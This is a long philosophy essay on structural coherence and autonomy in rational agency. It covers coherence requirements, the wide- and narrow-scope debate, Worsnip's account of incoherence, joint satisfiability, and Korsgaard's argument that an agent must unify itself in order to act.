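# Coherence and autonomy in rational agency, and how much of them formal coherence arguments capture

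## What it means for coherence and autonomy to be part of agency

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts. It has beliefs about how things are, ends it wants to bring about, and intentions to do particular things. Philosophers of action and decision theorists have long held that these states should fit together. Many add that an agent in the full sense governs itself rather than just following its strongest desire. Some philosophers think coherence and self-government are part of the very idea of an agent, others think they are only useful, and others deny that there is any general reason to have them.

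*Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip's 2023 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who intends to shop for groceries today. She believes that to do so she must get on her bike and leave now, but she does not intend to leave now. Her belief may be true and shopping may be a good idea, but there is still a fault in how her states of mind fit together, rather than in any one of them.

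The states in question are attitudes, meaning mental states directed at something. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, describes them as stances a person can take on the basis of reasons: belief, credence (a degree of confidence), intention, desire, preference, hope. Pains and perceptual experiences are not attitudes, so someone who believes a spoon in a glass of water is straight is not incoherent when it looks bent to her. Lacking an attitude can contribute to incoherence, and the shopper is incoherent partly because she lacks an intention. Structural coherence is the fit among an agent's attitudes, judged without asking whether each one is well supported. A coherence requirement is a rule that forbids some combination of them.

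### The requirements

These are the requirements that philosophers most often propose, each stated as the combination it rules out.

| Requirement | Forbidden combination |
| --- | --- |
| Belief consistency | Believing p and believing not-p |
| Closure | Believing p, believing that if p then q, and not believing q |
| Fit between belief and judged evidence | Believing p while believing that one's evidence does not adequately support p |
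| Probabilistic coherence | Credences that break the laws of probability, such as 0.7 in p and 0.4 in not-p |
| Intention consistency | Intending to do a thing and intending not to do it |
| Means-end coherence | Intending an end, believing that one will achieve it only if one now intends a certain means, and not intending that means |
| Enkrasia | Believing that one ought to do a thing and not intending to do it |
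| Acyclic preference | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |

Philosophers dispute several of these requirements. An author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains an error somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but some philosophers think she is still rational. Closure, taken literally, would require people to believe endless trivial consequences of what they already believe, so the philosopher John Broome limits it to consequences the agent cares about.

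Means-end coherence needs the most careful wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows that someone who intends an end but not a means to it is incoherent only if she believes that she must intend the means now to achieve the end. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if she thinks she could go by sea, because she doesn't believe that flying is necessary. Believing that something is necessary isn't enough either, unless she also believes that *intending* it is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she cannot do it painlessly, but she need not intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. The intention must also be needed now. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form that intention later.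 The philosopher Joseph Raz infers that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. The shopper's case is one, at least if she knows that she will not get on her bike by accident.

### Coherence and responding to reasons

The shopper might just be responding badly to her reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, and philosophers call an agent substantively rational when she responds correctly to such reasons. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that the relevant reasons are the ones her evidence supplies. Suppose a barman serves a customer petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. The fact that it is petrol is a strong reason against drinking it, but the customer is not irrational to drink it, because his evidence does not supply that reason. He would be irrational to take a glass of petrol for gin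 if he found it in a garage and it smelled of petrol.

Fogal and Worsnip use examples to argue that coherence differs from responding correctly to evidence and reasons. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. He has made one mistake, since his evidence is against his being Superman. If Tom has tried to fly several times and also believes that he cannot, his evidence supports this new belief, but his beliefs are now incoherent, which is a second mistake. His brother Tim also thinks he is Superman and concludes that he can fly. Tim's beliefs fit the evidence less well than Tom's but are more coherent. The same distinction applies to intentions. Talia pointlessly intends to count the blades of grass in her garden and knows that she must keep track of the running total, but she cannot be bothered to. She has no good reason to keep track, because the project is worthless, but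 she is still failing by the standard of her own goal.

We therefore need very little information to judge whether someone's attitudes are structurally coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that the two beliefs are incoherent without settling anything about tax or knowing what Ravi has read.

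Philosophers dispute this division. Broome uses "rationality" only for coherence. Kiesewetter, in his own work, instead tries to explain incoherence by reasons. On his view, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when, whatever the agent's situation, at least one of them must go against her reasons. The shopper example is difficult for this proposal. If her reasons permit her either to shop today or not to, each of her states is permissible on its own, including the absence of an intention to leave, but the three are still incoherent together. Defenders answer that forming an intention can change what one has reason to do, or that keeping an intention one will not carry out wastes time and attention. But the waste could be tiny, and that would not seem to make her less incoherent. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) holds that coherence matters but that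 theories of rationality cannot isolate it from their other standards.

### Which attitude has to change

The shopper can restore coherence by deciding to leave, by giving up on shopping today, or by dropping her belief about the deadline if she has grounds to. Whether rationality requires one of these in particular depends on how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs. Let E stand for her intention to shop, B for her belief that she must leave now, M for an intention to leave now, and R for "rationality requires that".

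- Narrow scope: (E and B) → R(M). If she has the end and the belief, rationality requires her to intend to leave.
- Wide scope: R(not: E and B and not-M). Rationality requires her not to hold this combination.

R(M) follows by ordinary logic from the narrow version and the facts about her. Deriving it from the wide version and the same facts requires the further principle that if p is true and rationality requires "if p then q", then rationality requires q. Most philosophers in the debate reject that principle.

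The difference looks pedantic until the end is a bad one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. The narrow version of enkrasia tells her to intend to do so. If there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, Ava has given herself a reason for mass murder by adopting a crazy belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and the wish to avoid it drove the modern debate. In his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, Stephen Darwall took on an argument that runs as follows:

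1. It is irrational not to intend the believed means to one's ends.
2. So a person who does not intend them is failing to respond to her reasons.
3. So a person's reasons depend heavily on her ends.

Darwall granted the premise but denied that the second step follows. Jo, who intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and thinks this requires a cleaver, is incoherent if she does not intend to use one, but it does not follow that she has any reason to use one.

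The wide-scope reading, now the usual one, gives this result directly, since Ava satisfies the requirement just as well by dropping her belief. Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder object that the two ways of complying are not equally good, since it is sensible to form an intention because one believes one ought to, while abandoning the belief because one lacks the intention looks like rationalization. Wide-scopers answer that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which. A harder problem arises if Ava *cannot* give up her belief. She can then comply only by intending the killing, so if she has a reason to comply, and reasons carry over to necessary means, she again has an unwanted reason to intend it. Broome denies that reasons carry over in this way. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning and intention, says instead that the reason for coherence lapses when an agent cannot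 change her mind.

Wide-scope requirements face a further difficulty when they apply across time. If a rule links a belief held this morning to an intention held this afternoon, then by the afternoon it is too late to give up the morning's belief, and the agent can comply only by forming the intention. Wide-scope requirements therefore work best as rules about the attitudes an agent holds at a single moment.

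### What "constitutive" means

Philosophers who say that coherence is part of agency call it "constitutive" of agency, and their favourite example of the term is chess. Some rules of chess determine whether someone is playing at all, while other norms apply to anyone who is playing. In the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Luca Ferrero writes that someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, whereas someone who blunders into checkmate is playing it badly. Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, notes that it is part of playing chess that one *should* not miss a chance to checkmate. A player who misses one is still playing chess, and the norm still applies to her.

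Coherence requirements need to work like the norm about checkmate. If they worked like the rule for rooks, an incoherent set of attitudes would not be a set of attitudes at all, and the shopper could not exist. A few philosophers accept that means-end incoherence is impossible in this way. They infer that there is no requirement of means-end coherence, because a genuine requirement must be one that people can break. The more common view separates being subject to a standard from meeting it. A constitutive requirement applies to a thing because of what that thing is, so something wholly unresponsive to it would not be a thing of that kind, but something partly responsive may fall short. *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* gives a version for action, on which, if every action has a certain aim, an action that misses the aim is still an action, though a defective one. The chess comparison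 is complicated by the fact that people sometimes play to lose. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, replies that "playing chess" is then too thin a description of what they are doing, just as "talking" is too thin a description of what a person is doing at a job interview.

One view is that coherence is constitutive of individual attitudes. Worsnip (2017), in *What is (In)coherence?*, proposes that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them together, and is fully aware of doing so, is disposed to give one up. Suppose the shopper is fully aware that she has to leave in order to shop and that she is not going to leave, yet she has no inclination to revise anything. On this view, she does not really intend to shop. This is a claim about what intentions are, not yet about what she ought to do. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*,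 similarly distinguishes the claim that a state that never responds to evidence is not a belief from the claim that beliefs ought to respond to evidence.

The other answer is agency as a whole. Christine Korsgaard, the leading Kantian in this debate, argues that someone who is always derailed by timidity, idleness or depression never really wills an end, and so does not exist as an agent. Her claim leaves more room than Worsnip's for a single lapse, since one missed shopping trip does not threaten anyone's agency. It is also more ambitious, because it concerns what makes someone a unified agent. Constitutivism is the view that norms of rationality, and perhaps of morality, get their authority from the nature of agency in this way.

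Both claims differ from the claim that coherence is useful. An instrumental requirement is worth meeting only because meeting it tends to bring about something else of value, so its worth depends on the circumstances. If the shop has closed early without the shopper knowing, her incoherence saves her a wasted ride. Whether she has a *reason* to be coherent is a separate question. Ferrero observes that the nature of a knife determines what makes a good knife, yet someone may have an excellent reason to destroy a perfect one that is about to become a weapon. The main charge constitutivists have to answer is that agency is like knives in this respect. Being generally coherent may be useful to the shopper, but that alone gives her no reason to be coherent on every occasion.

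### Two ideas of autonomy

"Autonomy" has several related meanings, two of which matter here. For Immanuel Kant, reason is autonomous when its authority comes from its own activity and not from some interest, desire or value outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes how Kant used this idea to argue against rival theories. If a theory holds that moral truths guide people only when they already want to be guided, it makes the will heteronomous, or dependent on a law from elsewhere. An autonomous agent in Kant's sense legislates for itself, but the law does not depend on individual taste. It is the categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles that could hold as laws for every rational agent. Korsgaard argues that an agent must be both effective, which requires means-end coherence, and autonomous, which requires conforming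 to the categorical imperative. By her reasoning, something that conforms to neither principle is not an agent, just as something that gives no shelter is not a house.

The other idea is self-governance, which means being guided by a standpoint that counts as one's own, both at a time and over time. It involves no universal law. Bratman connects it with coherence by arguing that every instance of means-end incoherence is a failure of self-governance, and that people have a reason to govern themselves. Coherence would be at most one part of self-governance. Suppose a man's strongest desire is for his health, but out of habit he forms an intention to smoke. He believes he must light up to do so, and he intends to light up. His intentions are means-end coherent, but it is much less clear that he is governing himself.

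An agent can be coherent without being autonomous. Sharon Street, who defends a Humean view on which reasons depend on each person's own values, thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to make people suffer as much as possible. If she is right, he might be fully guided by his own standpoint, but he would not be autonomous in Kant's sense, because he could not will his principle as a law for everyone.

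### Coherence in decision theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has its own notion of coherence, based on axioms for an agent's preferences among options, including gambles. The most familiar consequence of these axioms is the ban on cyclic preferences. An agent who satisfies the axioms has expected-utility coherence, which means that a theorist can represent her as maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some decision theorists would explain incoherence in general by the losses it invites, because a bookmaker or trader could in principle take money from an agent with incoherent credences or cyclic preferences. Kiesewetter and Worsnip doubt that this explanation covers every case, since there is no obvious way to take money from someone who merely fails to intend what she believes she ought to do.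 There is a similar doubt about the shopper, because her fault involves an intention and the axioms apply only to preferences. A theorist who infers preferences from behaviour could even say that she shows a preference for staying at home by staying there, which leaves no conflict to criticize. So it is an open question how far the axioms capture what philosophers mean by coherence, and whether satisfying all of them is necessary or sufficient for an agent to govern herself.

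## Whether coherence is part of having beliefs, preferences and intentions

Contradictory beliefs, weakness of will and cyclic preferences are all usually listed as forms of incoherence, but it isn't obvious what they have in common. Broome admits that he has no general method for telling genuine coherence requirements from bogus ones, and he defends his own list case by case, largely by intuition. Worsnip thinks the cases share a feature that comes from the attitudes themselves. On his view, part of what makes a state an intention rather than a wish is what happens when it clashes with the person's other attitudes.

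### Worsnip's account

On this account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is partly constitutive of those attitudes that anyone who holds them all is disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. Someone who lacks an attitude, as the shopper does, can "give up" the absence by forming the attitude. Full transparency means that a person knows and consciously believes that she has each of the states, without deceiving herself and without her mind being divided into parts that fail to communicate. She does not have to notice that the states conflict. The disposition must also come from the nature of the attitudes, so one person's inability to hold two attitudes together does not show that they are incoherent.

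In one of Worsnip's cases, a woman knows that her friend's partner is cheating and that the friend will soon find out. She intends to break the news herself. She believes that today is her last chance and that she can do it only by phoning, but she does not intend to phone. This is easy to imagine if she avoids thinking about the awkward call and so never connects these attitudes. It is much harder to imagine if she announces that she absolutely intends to tell her friend, that phoning today is the only way, and that she does not intend to phone. We would take her to be joking. Worsnip concludes that unless she is disposed to revise something, she does not really intend to tell her friend, though she may wish to. She could make that announcement and still wish to tell her friend, which is why means-end coherence applies to intentions and not to wishes.

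Another case concerns a philosopher with a free Saturday, who could work on his article, volunteer at a homeless shelter, or rewatch a series of *Friday Night Lights*. He prefers the article to the shelter, because the article matters and he can write it in his pyjamas. He prefers the shelter to the television, because it would be callous to choose television over helping people. But he prefers the television to the article, because he is tired and has no duty to write. He can keep these cyclic preferences because he compares only two options at a time. He can rule out the shelter, then compare the other two, and spend the day watching television without ever comparing that with volunteering. If he considered all three options together, he would feel pressure to change a preference. If he felt none, Worsnip would say that he has no overall preferences here, only conflicting desires.

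Incoherence therefore remains possible, because people are often not fully aware of their attitudes. A set of attitudes can be incoherent when nobody is thinking about it, just as a glass can be fragile when nobody is dropping it. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, counts it as a virtue of the view that it explains both why we tend to redescribe people who seem openly incoherent and how people can still be incoherent.

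Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, fits this account less well. Someone can think quite clearly that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity and that she is not going to. Worsnip replies that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the disposition to revise one's attitudes is weaker in akrasia, so other things can block it. This reply works only if judging that one ought to do something includes, by its nature, some disposition to intend to do it. As Kiesewetter points out, that is hard to reconcile with the view that such judgements are ordinary beliefs.

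Another worry is that defenders of the account can redescribe any counterexample to fit it. A dialetheist, a philosopher who holds that some contradictions are true, may sincerely report that she believes p and also believes not-p. Worsnip answers that any theory of belief will sometimes imply that people's reports about their own minds are wrong. That is fair, but the account then needs support from something other than our reactions to odd statements.

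### The argument from interpretation

An older argument gives some support to the view that coherence is part of having beliefs, preferences and intentions. On this argument, we can infer what people think from what they do only if we assume that their attitudes fit together. If a man wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we infer that he believes there is beer in it. Without that assumption, his walk would fit equally well with a belief that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage.

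Donald Davidson built a theory of mind on this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, he told interpreters to look for a theory that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis likewise required that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to someone give him good reasons for what he does. Daniel Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) applied the method to a chess-playing computer, whose moves an opponent can predict by treating it as a rational player that wants to win. Dennett held that something counts as an intentional system only relative to somebody's use of this strategy.

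The version in Davidson's *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985) runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is the particular belief or intention it is partly because of its relations to other attitudes and to action.
2. Many of those relations are relations of coherence.
3. So a creature whose states had none of these relations would have no beliefs or intentions.

Davidson illustrates the first two steps with the belief that it is about to rain. A state would hardly be that belief if it did not tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry take an umbrella. It would also be hard to identify as that belief in someone who thought that it always pours when it rains, but did not think it was about to pour. He infers that a creature has to be largely rational to have attitudes at all, so we cannot sensibly ask whether a creature with attitudes is rational in general. Someone who thinks that the causes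 of beliefs entirely determine their content would reject the first step, whereas Davidson thinks that causes only partly determine it.

The argument does not show that we must find people truthful and good in order to interpret them. People are bad at doing what they have most reason to do, and Worsnip notes that this seldom prevents us from understanding them. A man who goes to the fridge for a beer may be missing his child support hearing, and his belief that there is beer in the fridge may rest on a vague memory, but we can still infer that belief from his behaviour. An interpreter has to assume only that a person's attitudes tend to cohere when that person is aware of them.

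Davidson thinks that someone can believe p and also believe not-p, provided that the mind keeps the two beliefs in separate compartments. But he thinks nobody can believe the single proposition "p and not-p" while seeing that it has that form. He offers no fixed list of principles for the cases between these extremes. The more flagrant the irrationality we ascribe to a person, the less sure we can be that we have described any of their attitudes correctly.

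This makes the argument weaker for preferences than for beliefs about rain. Davidson imagines someone choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large to the medium and the medium to the small because each difference in rent is modest, but he prefers the small to the large because that difference is big. Offered all three, he takes the large house and explains that he prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is unavailable. Davidson concedes that he might have trouble saying why this is irrational, and that the argument that a bookmaker could exploit the tenant needs questionable assumptions. Davidson relies instead on the claim that everyone already accepts the principles of decision theory, so anyone who breaks them breaks his own rules. But the tenant's choices are easy to predict and his reasons are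 easy to follow. An interpreter needs some stable connection between what the tenant values and what he chooses, but that connection doesn't have to be a single ranking of the three houses.

### Conflict and the disposition to revise

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) argues that even if people do tend to drop one of two openly clashing attitudes, Worsnip's explanation of why they do so would be circular. A woman who discovers that she believes both p and not-p realizes that one belief has to go and reasons about which, whereas the thought of snow can bring Christmas to mind without any reasoning. The best explanation of her disposition to drop one belief is that she sees the conflict, but Worsnip wanted the disposition to explain what the conflict consists in. The objection does not assume that she has a concept of incoherence. Small children and some animals seem able to reason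 their way out of incoherence, so she need only recognize the feature that makes the combination untenable.

Worsnip had already answered a related charge, that he explains coherence through attitudes and attitudes through coherence. He replied that we can describe the dispositions, such as dropping an intention on noticing a certain belief, without mentioning coherence. That meets the related charge, but it leaves the 2023 objection unanswered because it doesn't explain why people have the dispositions. The version in his 2021 book is safer. Fogal notes in *When Things Fail to Fit Together* that Worsnip's book offers the disposition as a test for incoherence and stays neutral on whether incoherence consists in it.

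*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* proposes a different definition. The world satisfies a belief if the belief is true, and it satisfies an intention if the agent carries the intention out. A description of someone's attitudes at a given time is coherent just in case, and because, there is a logically possible world in which:

1. the world satisfies every attitude in the description, and
2. the description is still true of the person.

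Contradictory beliefs fail the first condition, and the shopper fails the second. In any world where she shops and is right that shopping depends on her now intending to leave, she now intends to leave, but as described she doesn't. If she could form the intention later, she would be coherent, because there would be a world in which the present description is true and she later forms the intention and shops. The definition therefore explains why means-end coherence concerns only intentions that the agent believes she needs now.

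Joint satisfiability also handles trivial consequences better than Worsnip's account. In a review of Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, Way (2022) finds it hard to make sense of someone who has p and "if p then q" clearly in mind but neither believes q nor is disposed to believe it. Worsnip's account therefore seems to make it incoherent not to draw the conclusion, even for someone who is not thinking about the matter, a result Worsnip rejects. Under joint satisfiability, this person is not incoherent, because p and q could both be true while she has no belief about q. She becomes incoherent if she also wants to believe q if and only if it is true. This gives a reason for Broome's rule that people need to draw only the conclusions they care about.

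John Brunero offers a closely related view in his 2020 book on instrumental rationality. He starts from the aims that attitudes have by nature. Belief aims to represent things correctly, and intention aims to control action effectively. Attitudes cohere if it is logically possible for them all to achieve their aims. But a missing attitude has no aim, so this account does not count as incoherent someone who believes p and "if p then q" but not q, since both beliefs may be true. Brunero responds by assigning the aim to the mechanisms that form beliefs. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* objects that a mechanism that has missed a conclusion can still achieve its aim by drawing it, so incoherence only means that it has more to do. One could require the mechanisms to succeed without further revisions, but that would bring the account very close to joint satisfiability. Brunero doubts that one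 theory will cover every case, and he leaves out akrasia and cyclic preferences.

Joint satisfiability covers cyclic preferences by treating a preference for A over B as a belief that A is better, all things considered. If someone's preferences run in a cycle, no possible world makes all the matching beliefs true. This works only for preferences that come with such beliefs. The Saturday philosopher might have his three preferences while thinking that none of his options is better overall, and then his preferences don't violate joint satisfiability. Kiesewetter doubts that such a cycle is irrational at all if it doesn't lead to cyclic intentions. On Worsnip's account it is still irrational, provided that no one could knowingly sustain it. The difference matters for decision theory, which defines preference without mentioning beliefs about what is better.

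Credences need an adjustment too, since a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. The paper proposes that credences are incoherent if some alternative set would be more accurate however the world turned out. For example, we can measure the error of credences of 0.7 in p and 0.4 in not-p by adding the squares of their distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0.

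| Credences in p and not-p | Error if p is true | Error if p is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair, which obeys the laws of probability, does slightly better either way.

Conflicting desires are harder for the view to explain. Someone who wants both to stay at a party and to go home doesn't seem incoherent, although no world satisfies both desires. The paper answers that such desires usually serve further desires, here for fun and for sleep, which some world could satisfy together. It accepts that conflicting desires are incoherent when they serve no further desire, which many people will find too harsh. The view also has trouble with akrasia, because someone's belief that they ought to apologize can be true while they carry out an intention not to. The paper is inclined to say that akrasia is not a form of incoherence.

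Despite this disagreement about what incoherence is, the joint satisfiability account still treats a disposition to revise as part of having an attitude. According to the paper, holding any attitude commits a person to its being satisfied, so a believer tends to respond to signs that her belief is false. If that is right, people are disposed to resolve conflicts among their attitudes because of the nature of each individual attitude and their ability to see that the attitudes cannot all be satisfied.

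### Whether people can be openly incoherent

People often lack that ability. *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence* (Daoust 2022) tests Worsnip's account against an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the narrower description cannot be more probable. Daoust reports that more than 80 per cent of participants ranked it higher, even when they had to compare the two directly. In later studies, many people still made the mistake after training in probability.

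The participants seem to have known what they were judging, which is all that full transparency requires, and most showed no inclination to change their minds. Worsnip could deny that the probability rule is a requirement of coherence, but it is a standard example of one. He could also say that something blocked the disposition to revise, but he would then need an independent account of what blocked it. The result is easier to explain if people revise when they *see* that their attitudes cannot all be right. Anyone who understands a belief and its negation sees at once that they cannot both be right. Seeing the conflict in the Linda case takes a further step, and the vivid description makes people less likely to take it.

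Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, goes further than Worsnip in the other direction and argues that nobody can violate the requirements. He separates occurrent attitudes, which are at work in a person's current thought or action, from dispositional ones, which the person has in store. He thinks that occurrent beliefs and intentions always satisfy the main requirements, because a report to the contrary, like the speech about the phone call, makes no sense. (His list covers contradictory beliefs, contradictory intentions, simple inferences and means-end coherence, so the Linda result does not bear on it directly.) He then argues that the requirements do not apply to stored attitudes:

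1. If a requirement applied to stored attitudes, anyone whose stored attitudes broke it would be irrational.
2. Anyone who is irrational is open to personal criticism, of a kind akin to blame.
3. Some people whose stored attitudes break it are not open to such criticism.
4. So the requirement does not apply to stored attitudes.

For the third step, Lee describes someone who decides at midnight to make an omelette for breakfast and knows that this means breaking eggs. In the morning she discovers an imminent conference deadline and works until noon without thinking about food. She still intends to make an omelette but never intends to break eggs. Lee compares her to a tenant by a quiet lake who is listening to loud music on headphones and does not hear a child drowning. Neither could reasonably have been expected to notice. If the requirements apply only where nobody can break them, they merely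 describe how active beliefs and intentions work, and so resemble the rule for moving a rook rather than the norm about checkmate.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. If irrationality can be a failure to meet a standard, with or without blame, the omelette-maker is irrational but excusable. Lee grants that her state of mind is less than ideal, and he presents the argument as conditional on his view of irrationality. It is more natural to say, with Worsnip, that her attitudes are incoherent and that she would correct them as soon as she noticed. The baffling speech shows only that we are strongly inclined to reinterpret anyone who claims that her occurrent attitudes clash, which is compatible with a brief or blocked lapse. If Lee were right, coherence would be even more firmly part of the nature of occurrent attitudes, but it would no longer be a standard that people could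 fail to meet.

### How much coherence an agent needs

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. We can easily ascribe all three beliefs to him because different ones guided him on different occasions. Ascribing them would be difficult if none had ever helped to guide his movements or conclusions. The argument from interpretation therefore supports local coherence, among attitudes that guide a person together.

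Full consistency across a whole mind is a much stronger demand. Worsnip's test reveals little about it, since nobody can keep thousands of beliefs in view at once. Joint satisfiability does require it, because a single impossible combination makes the complete description incoherent. By that standard, an author is incoherent if she believes each claim in her book and also believes that the book contains an error. So is Michelle, in Daoust's example, who plans to visit each of 20 cathedrals although she can afford only 19, because she expects at least one to be closed. Some philosophers would say that she only partly intends to visit each one. But her itinerary makes sense, and it would be strange to deny that she has plans. Joint satisfiability may describe an ideal here, but Michelle does not have to meet it to have intentions or to act on them.

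In another respect, having attitudes takes more than avoiding conflict. Fogal gives the Superman brothers a sister, Tam, who believes that Superman can fly and that he loves pasta, but otherwise takes no interest in him. Her beliefs don't conflict, but they don't support each other either, whereas Tim's belief that he can fly fits his belief that he is Superman. Fogal calls this positive fit strong coherence. The argument from interpretation depends on it, because the walk to the fridge reveals a belief only if the man's belief and intention together produce the walk. A creature whose states were all as unrelated as Tam's might never break a coherence requirement, but an interpreter would have no basis for attributing attitudes to it.

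So an agent needs many attitudes that jointly guide what it does, and some tendency to repair the conflicts it notices. It can have both while holding contradictory beliefs in different compartments, forgetting an omelette, or having cyclic preferences about its Saturdays. Satisfying all the axioms of expected utility requires far more, and nothing in the nature of belief or intention guarantees that an agent will do so. These arguments also don't establish what unites the compartments into the standpoint of one agent. They show only why each of Lewis's beliefs about Princeton had to connect with some of his other attitudes.

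## The argument that an agent must unify itself in order to act

Korsgaard bases the unity of an agent on action rather than belief. She thinks people make themselves into single agents by choosing what to do on principles they can regard as their own, and that nobody can act without doing this to some extent. If she is right, means-end coherence and autonomy in Kant's sense are both part of acting.

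Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, introduces the idea through Plato's comparison between a person and a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if the attacker is a soldier acting on its rulers' orders. A city's constitution settles who makes proposals, who decides on them and who carries out the decisions, and the city acts only when its citizens follow those procedures. Similarly, a thirsty person feels a desire to drink, decides whether to act on it, and carries out her decision. Korsgaard contrasts this with a view on which reason and passion are two forces and the stronger one moves the body. She objects that this view leaves out the person, who is only the place where the forces meet.

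The full argument, in Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009), runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent as a whole, and not just to some force at work in her.
2. So to act is to make oneself the cause of some end.
3. To be a *cause* of the end, the agent must take the means to it. Kant's hypothetical imperative requires this.
4. For the cause to be *herself*, she must choose on a principle that she wills as a universal law. The categorical imperative requires this.
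5. So both imperatives are constitutive of action.
6. People cannot avoid acting, because choosing to do nothing is also a choice.
7. So both imperatives apply to everyone.

Something like the first premise is hard to avoid. Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber realizes that he would be safer if he let go, and the thought unnerves him so much that he does. His own state of mind caused the movement, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Followers of Hume, who explain action by beliefs and desires, answer that an agent's attitudes have to cause the movement in the right way. Korsgaard requires more, because she denies that an action can be the effect of forces working in the agent. Schlosser, in *Review of Self-Constitution*, objects that she assumes what she needs to prove. A Humean can agree that an agent is an organized system rather than a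 bundle of desires, and still hold that its actions are the effects of states within it.

The third step is the most secure. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, argues that to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, which includes setting oneself to take the means. Someone can merely want to be healthy without having any reason to exercise, but if she makes health her end, she has to do something about it. Korsgaard rejects Kant's view that hypothetical imperatives get their power to move us from our desires, so that only the categorical imperative needs a special defence. She thinks the rule that one must take the means to one's ends applies to everyone, whatever they want, and she derives both imperatives from the idea that an action is the agent's own exercise of causal power. But even if the two imperatives have the same kind of source, the categorical imperative is harder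 to accept. A creature that never took the means to anything would bring nothing about on purpose, but it is much less obvious that a creature that never willed universal laws would do nothing of its own.

### Willing for one occasion only

Korsgaard supports the fourth step with an argument against what she calls particularistic willing. In Kant's vocabulary, a maxim is a person's own principle of doing a certain act for a certain end. To will a maxim particularistically is to will it for this occasion alone, with no implications for any other, so the agent needs no reason to drop it afterward.

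Her target is narrower than it sounds, because she allows a principle to have exceptions. She calls a principle general if it covers most cases of some kind, so that an exception needs no explanation. An absolutely universal principle covers every case of exactly its kind. A provisionally universal principle covers every case unless there is a good reason why not, and anyone who finds an exception has to revise it. Everyday causal beliefs are provisionally universal. We expect a struck match to light, other things being equal, and if it doesn't we look for a draught or a splash of water. Similarly, someone might become a doctor because they want to. If everyone did the same the economy would collapse, so their maxim ought to mention that society needs doctors. An agent can therefore will a universal law and still have a new and very specific maxim for each occasion, or change their mind for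 a reason.

The argument against particularistic willing has five steps:

1. Suppose someone wants to do two incompatible things and chooses one of them. To regard the choice as her own doing, she must identify with the principle on which she chose. Otherwise the principle is a third force that tipped the balance while she looked on.
2. A particularistic willer has no principle apart from the desire she acts on. She cannot even adopt the rule of doing whatever she feels like, because that rule covers other occasions too.
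3. So she has to identify completely with each desire as she acts on it.
4. Then nothing distinguishes her from her desires, and there is only a series of unrelated impulses.
5. So particularistic willing is not willing, and anyone who wills must regard her maxim as at least provisionally a universal law.

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, points out that this conclusion is modest. Willing a maxim universally means regarding one's act as worth doing for the sake of one's end in all relevantly similar circumstances. On a plausible view of reasons, this is the same as treating the end as a reason. So the argument would show that agents must act on what they take to be reasons, which many philosophers of action already believe.

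Garnett doubts that the argument shows even this. His first objection concerns the contrast between principles and desires. People have desires about their desires, as when a man wants his wish for a quiet life to win out over his ambition. If he identifies with that higher-order desire, he does not experience it as merely a third force alongside the other two. Korsgaard might reply that he could step back from it and see it as just another desire, but an agent can also step back from a principle and see her attachment to it as just another fact about her psychology. Elsewhere, Korsgaard answers this regress by saying that some principles are constitutive of choosing and so need no further principle behind them. As Garnett says, she cannot use that answer here, because the argument is supposed to prove that there are such principles. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act,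 and they act on whatever they then identify with.

Garnett's second objection is that an agent need not identify with anything general, whether a principle or a desire. He takes an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she cannot do it. She has not changed her mind about the reasons, but she wants to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her to act. It would therefore be odd to say that she was passively moved by an impulse.

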